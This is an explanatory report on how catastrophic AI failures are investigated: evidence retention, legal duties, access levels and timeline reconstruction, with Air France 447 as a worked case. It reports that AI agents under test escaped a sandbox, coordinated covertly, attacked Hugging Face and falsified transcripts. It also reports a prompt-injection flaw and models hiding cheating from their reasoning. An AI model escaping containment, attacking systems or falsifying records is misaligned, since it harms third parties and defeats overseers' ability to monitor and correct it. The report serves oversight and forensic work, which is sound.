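# Technical investigation of catastrophic AI failures: evidence, legal powers and disputed findings

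## What a technical investigation is and who conducts one

A technical investigation is an inquiry into how and why a system failed, intended to prevent the same failure from happening again. Investigators gather records and physical evidence, work out the order of events, test possible causes and recommend changes. Aviation has detailed international rules for this work, and some governments have similar investigative bodies for railways, shipping and chemical plants. The practice was extended to advanced AI in 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

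### Purpose, and the difference from legal proceedings

The best-known statement of an investigation's purpose is in *Annex 13* (2024), which sets the rules for accident investigations in member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. Under these rules, the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. ICAO reached this position in stages. It adopted the first edition in 1951, addressed the objective of an investigation in a 1975 amendment, and added a provision in 1994 on keeping proceedings over blame separate from the investigation. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) repeats that a court or authority seeking to assign liability must hold its own proceedings.

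The same idea applies to investigators' conclusions. The Annex defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. It defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. ICAO adds to both definitions that identifying a cause or contributing factor does not imply fault or administrative, civil or criminal liability. An investigator can therefore list both a badly placed switch and a gap in the training rules without asking whether the people responsible for them broke a legal duty.

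Legal proceedings start from that duty. A criminal prosecutor has to prove that a particular person or company committed a defined offence, and in common-law countries the proof must be beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant seeks money or a court order and has to show, usually on the balance of probabilities, that a defendant is legally responsible for a harm. A regulator enforcing its rules decides whether a company broke them and what penalty or remedy should follow. Any of these cases can end, for example in a settlement, without revealing much about why the system failed. A technical investigation can find that everyone followed the rules but that the rules were inadequate.

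California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is an example of the legal route. State Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. He accuses them of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants an injunction, an order to abate the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation he proves. No court has yet tested the allegations. A good explanation of why the models behaved as they did might help his case, but he is not asking the court for one.

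In practice the two kinds of inquiry affect each other. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing the attack as the work of "rogue" or "misaligned" AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions. They warn that investigations that concentrate on model behaviour and neglect the design environment and management's decisions risk providing the company with a defence. This is a fair criticism of a narrow investigation, but it is weaker against technical investigation as ICAO defines it. ICAO's definition counts omissions and conditions as causes, and a management decision to run a test with fewer safeguards is one such condition. An investigation that examines only the AI system is therefore incomplete, and investigators can complete it without ruling on anybody's guilt.

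### The AI terms

A model is a computer system that responds to input with text, commands or other output. Its behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, and few of its rules are written by programmers. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model, so the developer, the company that trains and operates it, guards the weights closely.

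An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. One model can drive thousands of agents at once, each a separate run.

A transcript records the instructions, reasoning, actions and results of one agent run. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. Investigators find it very useful but cannot take it at face value, since it may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour.

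An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method. Some evaluations involve dangerous work, such as breaking into software, and developers run these in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents find and exploit flaws in software. Some agents escaped their sandbox. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the board at about 1,200 between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts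 AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its own models' part in it on 21 July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions. They found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, IBTimes UK reported.

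Two further accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a technical report. The other account came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its two investigators had worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on terms agreed with OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

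### Who investigates

In aviation, governments agree in advance on who investigates an accident. ICAO's short fact sheet *Accident Investigation* explains that the state where the accident happens opens the inquiry and may delegate the work to another state or a regional body. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each appoint a representative to take part. A preliminary report is due within thirty days. The final report should follow within twelve months if possible. If it does not, the investigating state must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

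Since 2016, ICAO has also required each state to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. Independence matters because the agency that certified an aircraft may have contributed to its crash.

Few other fields have arrangements this complete, and after a large failure several kinds of investigator may turn up at once.

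| Investigator | Who appoints it | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent accident board | The government, under a standing law | Finding causes and recommending safety changes | US National Transportation Safety Board |
| Temporary commission | A president, legislature or agency head, for one event | Explaining a single disaster and proposing reforms | The commission President Reagan appointed after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 |
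| Statutory public inquiry | A minister, under an inquiries law | Establishing facts, largely in public, and recommending changes | The UK's Grenfell Tower Inquiry |
| Regulator | The government appoints its heads; the agency opens its own cases | Finding and correcting breaches of the rules it enforces | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Legislature | A committee or its chair | Overseeing government and industry, and preparing laws | US Senate subcommittee |
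| Outside experts invited by the company | The company | Giving an independent view on questions the company has agreed to | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
| The company itself | Its management | Repairing the fault, and answering to customers and authorities | OpenAI's own technical report |

Investigators from the lower four rows of the table have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face incident. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida individually. (An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and here acts much like an enforcing regulator.) Such public authorities can often issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or give testimony, but METR had no power to do so.

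The detailed technical accounts published by the end of August were separate pieces of work by the attacked company, the developer and the researchers the developer had invited. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. An aviation inquiry has an investigator-in-charge, who is responsible for organising and controlling the whole inquiry. None of these three teams had that authority over the others, so a reader who finds a discrepancy between the accounts has no official finding to consult.

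Recent American guidance leaves much of the first response to developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October 2026. Under these practices, the developer should preserve evidence, reconstruct what its agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report before the system goes back into operation. These steps make up most of a technical investigation, but they are voluntary, and the company carrying them out has a direct interest in the findings.

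### What counts as catastrophic

The word has a legal meaning in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, with any later fine-tuning included in the count. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to either of two harms:

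- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The Act's exclusions include lawful activity of the federal government and information that was already publicly available in much the same form.

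This defines a risk, which can exist even if nobody has been harmed. The Act uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that have happened. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as well as loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights that leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

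The Hugging Face attack resembles the conduct described in the Act quite closely, since it was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their sandbox. However, its scale falls short, as the published accounts describe access to five customer datasets and no deaths or injuries. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the incident. The deception clause looks like the nearest fit, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but anyone relying on the clause would still have to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI has asked the state to widen the Act. According to Diario TI, the proposed change would require developers to monitor models during training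 and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass other organisations' security controls.

Other recent incidents did less damage or are less well documented. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed in October that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer notes that the department processed none of them. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents, though IBTimes UK cautions that these were not necessarily all successful attacks. Nothing in these accounts, which run to mid-November 2026, comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

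Evidence on how to investigate an AI catastrophe has to come from serious incidents, near misses and other industries. Aviation investigators have good reason to learn from events that ended well, because a near collision can reveal the same faults as a collision. ICAO defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, and notes that a serious incident and an accident differ "only in the result".

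The argument applies only partly to AI. The American guidance of October defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Neither definition requires that a catastrophe was likely. Investigators can learn something about how agents cross boundaries from an agent that files a form on the wrong website, but very little about how to work after a failure that has killed people or destroyed the machines holding the logs. The closest experience of such work comes from industries that have already had disasters.

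## What evidence an AI failure leaves and how it is preserved or lost

Nearly all the evidence of an AI failure is in computer records, and most of these exist only if someone arranged to keep them before the failure. A log of an agent's actions can show what it did, but investigators need other records to find out why, and different organisations may hold them.

### The main records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the information useful for investigating an incident into three categories. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the agent and each of its parts. System documentation and access covers how the developer built and configured the system, and the means to run it again. Tool information covers the browsers, programming environments, accounts and other services the agent used.

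Transcripts, the logs of an agent's activity, are usually the best starting point for working out what it did. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. The developer normally holds the transcripts, although a business that builds a product on another company's model may keep its own. They disappear when the retention period ends. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it.

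A model's chain of thought can reveal a false assumption or a plan that its actions alone leave unclear. Developers hold this record and often treat it as sensitive, so public incident databases seldom contain it. Even a complete record may lack the evidence investigators need. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and others on models that cheated at tasks, which found that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought can lead it to conceal the behaviour.

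The system prompt is the text a developer places before every user's input. It can explain a change in behavior that affects many users at once. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a modification of the system prompt. An investigator who saw only the corrected prompt would have missed the cause. The product's operator has the earlier versions if it saved them before each edit.

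Ordinary software writes tool and network logs, so investigators can check a transcript against them. The logs can show which program ran, which computers connected and when. The developer holds some of them, and cloud companies and other service providers hold the rest. Some records are in unexpected places, such as the message board in the Hugging Face incident, which was inside a repository for software packages. Logs can also be incomplete. The log of an agent that operates a browser may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

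To rerun a model under the conditions of the failure, investigators need the same weights, surrounding software and settings, including the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the random seed. Only the developer has all of these. The files are stable, but a developer can replace or withdraw a model without changing the product's name.

Training and evaluation records can show where a behaviour came from and whether earlier tests gave any sign of it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Investigators would struggle to test that explanation without a log of every change, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep one for each new version. These records also stay with the developer,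 and evidence is lost if staff discard old datasets or never write down what they changed.

Staff messages fall outside the three categories, which describe the AI system more than the people running it. Emails, chats and approvals can show who knew about a fault and who accepted a risk, so investigators need them when they count management decisions among the causes. The company holds these records and often deletes them automatically. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve relevant staff chats. Google's system deleted many of them after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them.

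The victim's logs are the main evidence outside the developer's control. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, advises companies to keep such logs where agents cannot reach them and to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim to check. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound. A victim's logs cover only what reached its systems, so they do not contain the agent's instructions or chain of thought. They also expire if the victim does not know to keep them.

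EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public advisories alone, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had neither filtered out the malicious text nor blocked the resulting disclosure. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs, and investigators would need the transcript, the chain of thought and Microsoft's record of what it changed to choose between them.

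### What each level of access can establish

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations into three levels by how much access the investigator has. It offers these levels as a rough guide, since real access is often a mixture of them.

| Level | What the investigator can reach | Who typically has it | Questions it can help answer |
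|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and training settings, as well as the records of use | The developer | Did training produce the behaviour? Did someone tamper with the model? |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, stored documents and tool records, but no weights or training data | A business using another company's model | What did the agent do, and on what input? Did a malicious document or instruction set it off? |
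| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and their timing | A regulator or response team called in afterwards | Does the system behave harmfully, and in what pattern? |

In the paper's hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used for fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower set of data. The firm shows that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference library does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its transaction checks ran as configured. The regulator builds an imitation of the system from its outputs and shows that the harm is systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs. By then the provider has also updated the model. The paper assigns high confidence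 to the provider's finding, medium to the firm's and low to the regulator's.

Those ratings describe the evidence on the assumption that the investigator is honest. In practice, the developer is usually the one with white-box access, and it has the most to lose from the findings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that white-box methods for tracing behaviour back to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. A developer's "high confidence" finding therefore still needs independent checking. METR read transcripts and ran experiments on OpenAI's models, so its access was closest to grey-box.

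The same paper ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears and advises investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence within reach first. The working memory of the chips that run the model comes first, since it may be overwritten during a single request. The complete text that the model received, including any documents the software fetched for it, comes second and is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Network traffic and the memory of the host computer follow, then stored logs, reference documents and records of the agent's actions. The weights and training data last longest.

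An outside investigator therefore has trouble getting evidence at both ends of the list, because the short-lived evidence is gone before the investigator arrives and the developer holds the long-lived evidence. The ranking is reasonable, but the paper describes its procedure as a first scaffold and does not test it on a set of real investigations.

### How evidence is lost

Some evidence is never recorded or stored. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes asking organisations for logs and hearing three days later that they could not find them, or had never stored them despite believing that they did. This is one practitioner's experience, and she gives no figures. Ordinary network monitoring may also miss what happens inside an AI agent's run. The National Institute of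 Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and one of its technical priorities was to record activity at the level of the model's reasoning, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Even when a log exists, it can be of little use. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) summarises a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in August. The guide warns about logs that arrive too late, have unreliable timestamps or have been reduced to summaries that prove inadequate when analysed.

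Other evidence expires or is overwritten. Wityak says that firewall records of connections to AI services are often the first to go. More is lost when detection or notification is delayed, and recent delays have been long. TechRadar reports that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. In each case, a victim that kept logs for 30 days and noticed nothing itself would have had no record of the event by then.

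Amazon Web Services (2026) advises organisations to check that they keep logs for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect a problem. This is a useful minimum, but it is too short for problems that take longer than average to detect, which give the attacker or agent the most time to act. It would be safer to base the retention period on the longest plausible delay in detection.

If the developer has updated the model since the incident, an outsider's tests may be examining a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", which they describe as a missing capability. It would create a timestamped link, which others could verify, between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it.

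People or AI agents may also alter the records. Agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so investigators cannot assume that a transcript is accurate just because a computer wrote it.

A common protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes the file. The person who collects the evidence records the hash and signs it digitally. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) reports that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, has published a method for signing models and the records that describe them. Hashes and signatures can reveal changes made after signing but not whether a record was already false when the signer received it, so an investigator still has to compare the record with logs from a separate system.

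Finally, evidence may survive but be out of the investigator's reach. Weights and training data are trade secrets, and transcripts may contain personal information. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) notes that a business's contract with its AI supplier may not entitle it to the supplier's help with a forensic investigation. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding a record or never made it, a question that also arose in the dispute over Boeing's records after the Alaska Airlines 1282 accident.

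### Flight recorders

Aviation dealt with several of these problems by deciding in advance what an aircraft must record. Airliners carry two protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls, and must keep at least the last 25 hours. US rules require at least 88 kinds of measurement on large airliners built since late 2002. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, radio calls and background sounds.

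Both recorders are built to survive a crash that destroys the aircraft. The usual certification standard requires the memory to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and immersion at a depth of about 6,000 metres. A beacon sends out pulses of sound for 90 days so searchers can find the recorder under water.

The voice recorder had a weakness similar to a short log-retention period. It records in a loop, and for years the usual minimum length was two hours. This works well after a crash, because the recorder loses power and stops. If the aircraft lands safely and its electrical systems stay on, the recorder keeps running and overwrites the recording of the event.

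In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway on which four airliners were waiting, and climbed away just in time. Later use of the aircraft overwrote the cockpit voice recording before anyone secured it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended 25-hour voice recorders the following year. Investigators lost another recording in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft, because nobody cut the recorder's power in time.

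ICAO now requires cockpit voice recorders to keep 25 hours of audio on large airliners that received their first airworthiness certificate in or after 2022. The US Federal Aviation Administration had proposed 25-hour recorders for newly built aircraft only, partly because of the cost of refitting old ones, but in 2024 Congress gave airlines six years to fit the new recorders to existing passenger aircraft.

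AI has no equivalent of a flight recorder, but a developer could copy two features of one by fixing a list of what to record and storing the records separately from the system that might fail. A retention period chosen for obvious disasters can be too short for near misses, as the rules for cockpit voice recorders show. People may take days to report a near miss in aviation, and AI incidents have gone unreported for months.

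### Legal duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that sets retention periods for AI records. Its retention duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to log events automatically | Throughout the system's lifetime |
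| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation and related compliance records | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

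The Act is in force, but these duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even when they apply, the duties would not cover many failures at developers. An in-house hacking test is not a high-risk use, and the Act excludes research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market.

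Three American state laws require developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) examines these laws and objects that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could then report an incident on time and let the logs expire on their normal schedule without breaching the reporting duty.

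General US law fills part of this gap. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for failing to do so. Courts can also order a company to stop deleting data. In the New York Times Company's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Malkin, 2026, *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*). But these protections apply only when a dispute is expected or under way, and they cover only evidence relevant to that dispute. They do not specify what a developer should record beforehand.

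*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve. It also recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both are needed because a preservation rule triggered only by a reportable incident would not have covered the Hugging Face incident if, as Californian officials said, it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

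The most detailed list of what to keep is in the voluntary federal practices of October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask developers to preserve the following, as far as an investigation needs them:

- model weights, and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training)
- the environments in which the agents ran
- sandbox and network logs
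- rejected actions and tool calls

The guidance sensibly includes rejected actions, since an attempt that a safeguard blocked can reveal a near miss. Under the guidance, developers should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot interfere with and that are detailed enough to reconstruct the agents' actions and reasoning. The guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so it fits the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack much more closely than the EU's logging rules do. Its weaknesses are that it is voluntary and that it lets the developer decide how much information an investigation needs.

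NIST may revise its general guide to log management to cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Objections to keeping more

The US government's experience supports the objection about cost. After investigators of the SolarWinds hacking campaign found that several federal agencies lacked the logs they needed, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in 2021 to keep priority logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 more in cheaper "cold" storage. The OMB withdrew that order in May 2026. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) quotes the OMB's conclusion that keeping vast amounts of data with no clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new baseline is six months of searchable logs and 12 months of retrievable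 ones, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

Storage cost is a weak reason to discard transcripts of dangerous tests, though it is a good reason not to keep everything. Models read and write in short pieces of text called tokens, and a million tokens take up roughly 4 megabytes. Ten thousand transcripts of that length would occupy about 40 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A single checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes, or 50 times as much as the transcripts. Full copies of the computing environment can also be large. A developer could reasonably keep every transcript from a high-risk evaluation and be more selective about checkpoints. Reading the material is a separate expense. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models during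 its investigation.

Privacy is a stronger objection where the logs contain customers' conversations. In the New York Times case, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, and Malkin points out that people use chatbots for personal reflection and something close to counselling. Keeping logs for a long time exposes all of those users, although an investigator may need only a few of the conversations. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer if an investigation requires it. Incident reports would contain redacted versions, and investigators would get fuller records on request.

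The objection is much weaker for internal tests, where agents write most of the text, though transcripts of an attack may still include data taken from the victim. The National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with privacy and data-minimisation duties before an incident.

Long retention also creates a security risk. Archived attack transcripts may contain stolen passwords and working methods for breaking into software, and the developer must guard every extra copy of a model's weights. Retaining weights adds little risk while the developer is still using and protecting them anyway, but it adds more when the developer would otherwise have deleted a dangerous experimental model. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine sensitive systems on the developer's premises, which avoids sending out more copies, although the developer must still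 guard the original.

Together, the objections support keeping different records for different periods. Ezell and colleagues would keep logs longer where an agent has powerful tools or does work where a failure could be severe. A six-month retention period would have outlasted all three delays that TechRadar lists, the longest by about two months.

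## Reconstructing the sequence of events from incomplete records

Investigators need to know what happened, and in what order, before they can test explanations of why. A single record rarely covers all of a complex failure, so they have to piece together a timeline from several incomplete ones.

### The procedure

The work usually follows these steps, although investigators go back to earlier ones whenever new records turn up:

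1. Collect records from independent sources. If two logs are copies of the same original, an error in the original appears in both, so they count as one source.
2. Align the clocks. Computer clocks drift, organisations use different time zones, and some systems record when a message arrived while others record when it left. An event that appears in two records, such as a login, reveals the difference between their clocks.
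3. Link each effect to the action that produced it. If a file appeared on a server at 14:05, investigators look for the command that put it there. If they cannot find one, they are probably missing a record.
4. Mark the gaps. A silent hour in a log may mean that nothing happened, that recording stopped or that someone deleted the entries.
5. Estimate how much is missing. A common way is to take a random sample of events from one source and count how many appear in another.
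6. Revise the timeline when new data arrive, and keep the old version so that others can see what changed.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The investigators worked without the flight recorders for almost two years and could then check their account against the recorded data.

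An automatic system called ACARS sent short messages from the aircraft by satellite. It reported the aircraft's position every ten minutes and sent maintenance messages when the onboard computers detected a fault. The French accident investigation authority, BEA (2009), counted 26 maintenance messages from the flight. Two had arrived the evening before and concerned the configuration of a toilet. The other 24 arrived between 02:10 and 02:15, just before contact ended.

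These messages indicated that the aircraft's airspeed measurements disagreed. They also narrowed the search area, since the last position was timed at 02:10:34 and the last message at 02:14:26. BEA estimated that the aircraft could not have travelled more than 40 nautical miles (74 km) from the last position before it hit the water.

The messages were much weaker evidence of the exact order of events. The communications provider's server assigned their times, which showed when each message reached the server, not when the fault occurred. A gap between two messages could mean that nothing new had failed or that the satellite link had dropped. According to FlightGlobal, BEA's director, Paul-Louis Arslanian, warned that the messages were "not designed for investigations". He thought the faults were probably connected with the crash but saw no direct evidence that they had caused it.

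Searchers found floating debris on 6 June, but searches in 2009 and 2010 failed to find the wreck on the seabed. For the 2010 search, a group of oceanographers worked backwards from where bodies and debris had turned up. They discarded paths they considered outliers and drew a rectangle they described as a 95% confidence zone. Sonar teams covered the rectangle but did not find the wreck.

BEA then asked a team of search analysts to combine all the evidence, including the failed searches. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they did it. Their method was Bayesian, which means that they started with a probability for every possible location and adjusted it as evidence came in. The starting map mixed three scenarios:

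- The wreck was equally likely to be anywhere within 40 nautical miles of the last position (weight 0.35).
- The aircraft came down about as close to its last position as in nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising height. All nine had ended within 20 nautical miles (weight 0.35).
- The wreck lay where a simulation placed it by drifting the recovered bodies backwards through estimated winds and currents (weight 0.30).

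The team chose the weights by judgement after discussion with the BEA. It gave the drift scenario the lowest weight because the estimates of ocean currents were so uncertain. The team then drew 75,000 points from the mixture, each one a possible location of the wreck.

Every failed search lowered the weight of the points it had covered. If $w_n$ is the weight of point $n$, and $p_n$ is the probability that the search would have found a wreck lying there, the new weight is

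$$\tilde{w}_n = \frac{(1-p_n)\,w_n}{\sum_m (1-p_m)\,w_m}$$

The denominator makes the new weights add up to 1. For the two sonar searches, the team set $p_n$ at 0.9 inside the area covered. They trusted the first six days of aerial and surface searching much less. Competent searchers seemed very unlikely to see no debris in that time, so the team assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

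The hardest probability to estimate was that of the ships hearing the recorders' underwater beacons. The team put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8, and the chance of hearing a working one within range at 0.9. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If either both survived or both failed, the chance was 72%. The team favoured the second assumption and settled on 77%.

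An example shows how much depended on this figure. Suppose an area held 60% of the probability before the ships searched it. Finding nothing multiplies that 0.6 by 0.23, giving 0.138, and leaves the other 0.4 unchanged, so the area's share falls to 0.138 out of 0.538, or about 26%. But if both beacons were broken, the silence is not evidence of where they were, and the area should keep its 60%.

The team doubted that the beacons had worked, so it drew a second map that assumed neither had. In April 2011, a week into a new search, a sonar team found the wreck near the centre of the circle, at a depth of about 14,000 feet. The second map had given that spot a high probability. The ships had covered the same area in 2009 and heard nothing. A recovered beacon made no signal when BEA later connected it to a fully charged battery.

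Stone and colleagues conclude that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. They are judging their own method, and nobody can rerun the search to check. A comment published with the paper, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), makes a narrower point that is easier to accept: the wreck would have stayed lost if searchers had ruled out the area that the ships had already covered. Likewise, when investigators search computer logs and find nothing, how much they learn depends on how likely the search was to find evidence that was there.

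Underwater robots recovered the flight recorders from AF 447 in early May 2011. BEA (2011) wrote that there had been no hope of fully understanding the accident from the information available until then. The recorders showed what the crew had done, which maintenance messages could not. According to the findings reprinted in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, the left-hand and standby speed displays disagreed for just under a minute. The pilot kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet before it fell. The last recorded values, in an update from BEA, show it descending at 10,912 feet per minute with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon.

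AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes BEA's final account that ice probably blocked the speed probes temporarily and inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the aircraft. The maintenance messages had therefore pointed to a real fault, but an investigator with only those messages could easily have mistaken a fault that lasted less than a minute for the full cause of the accident.

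During the descent the stall warning stopped because the aircraft was flying so slowly that its computers treated the measurements behind the warning as invalid. Someone reading the recorder data might wrongly conclude that the crew had recovered.

### The agents' messages and transcripts

The METR and Redwood investigators had far more material than they could read. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July 2026, and nearly all their data came from the last week.

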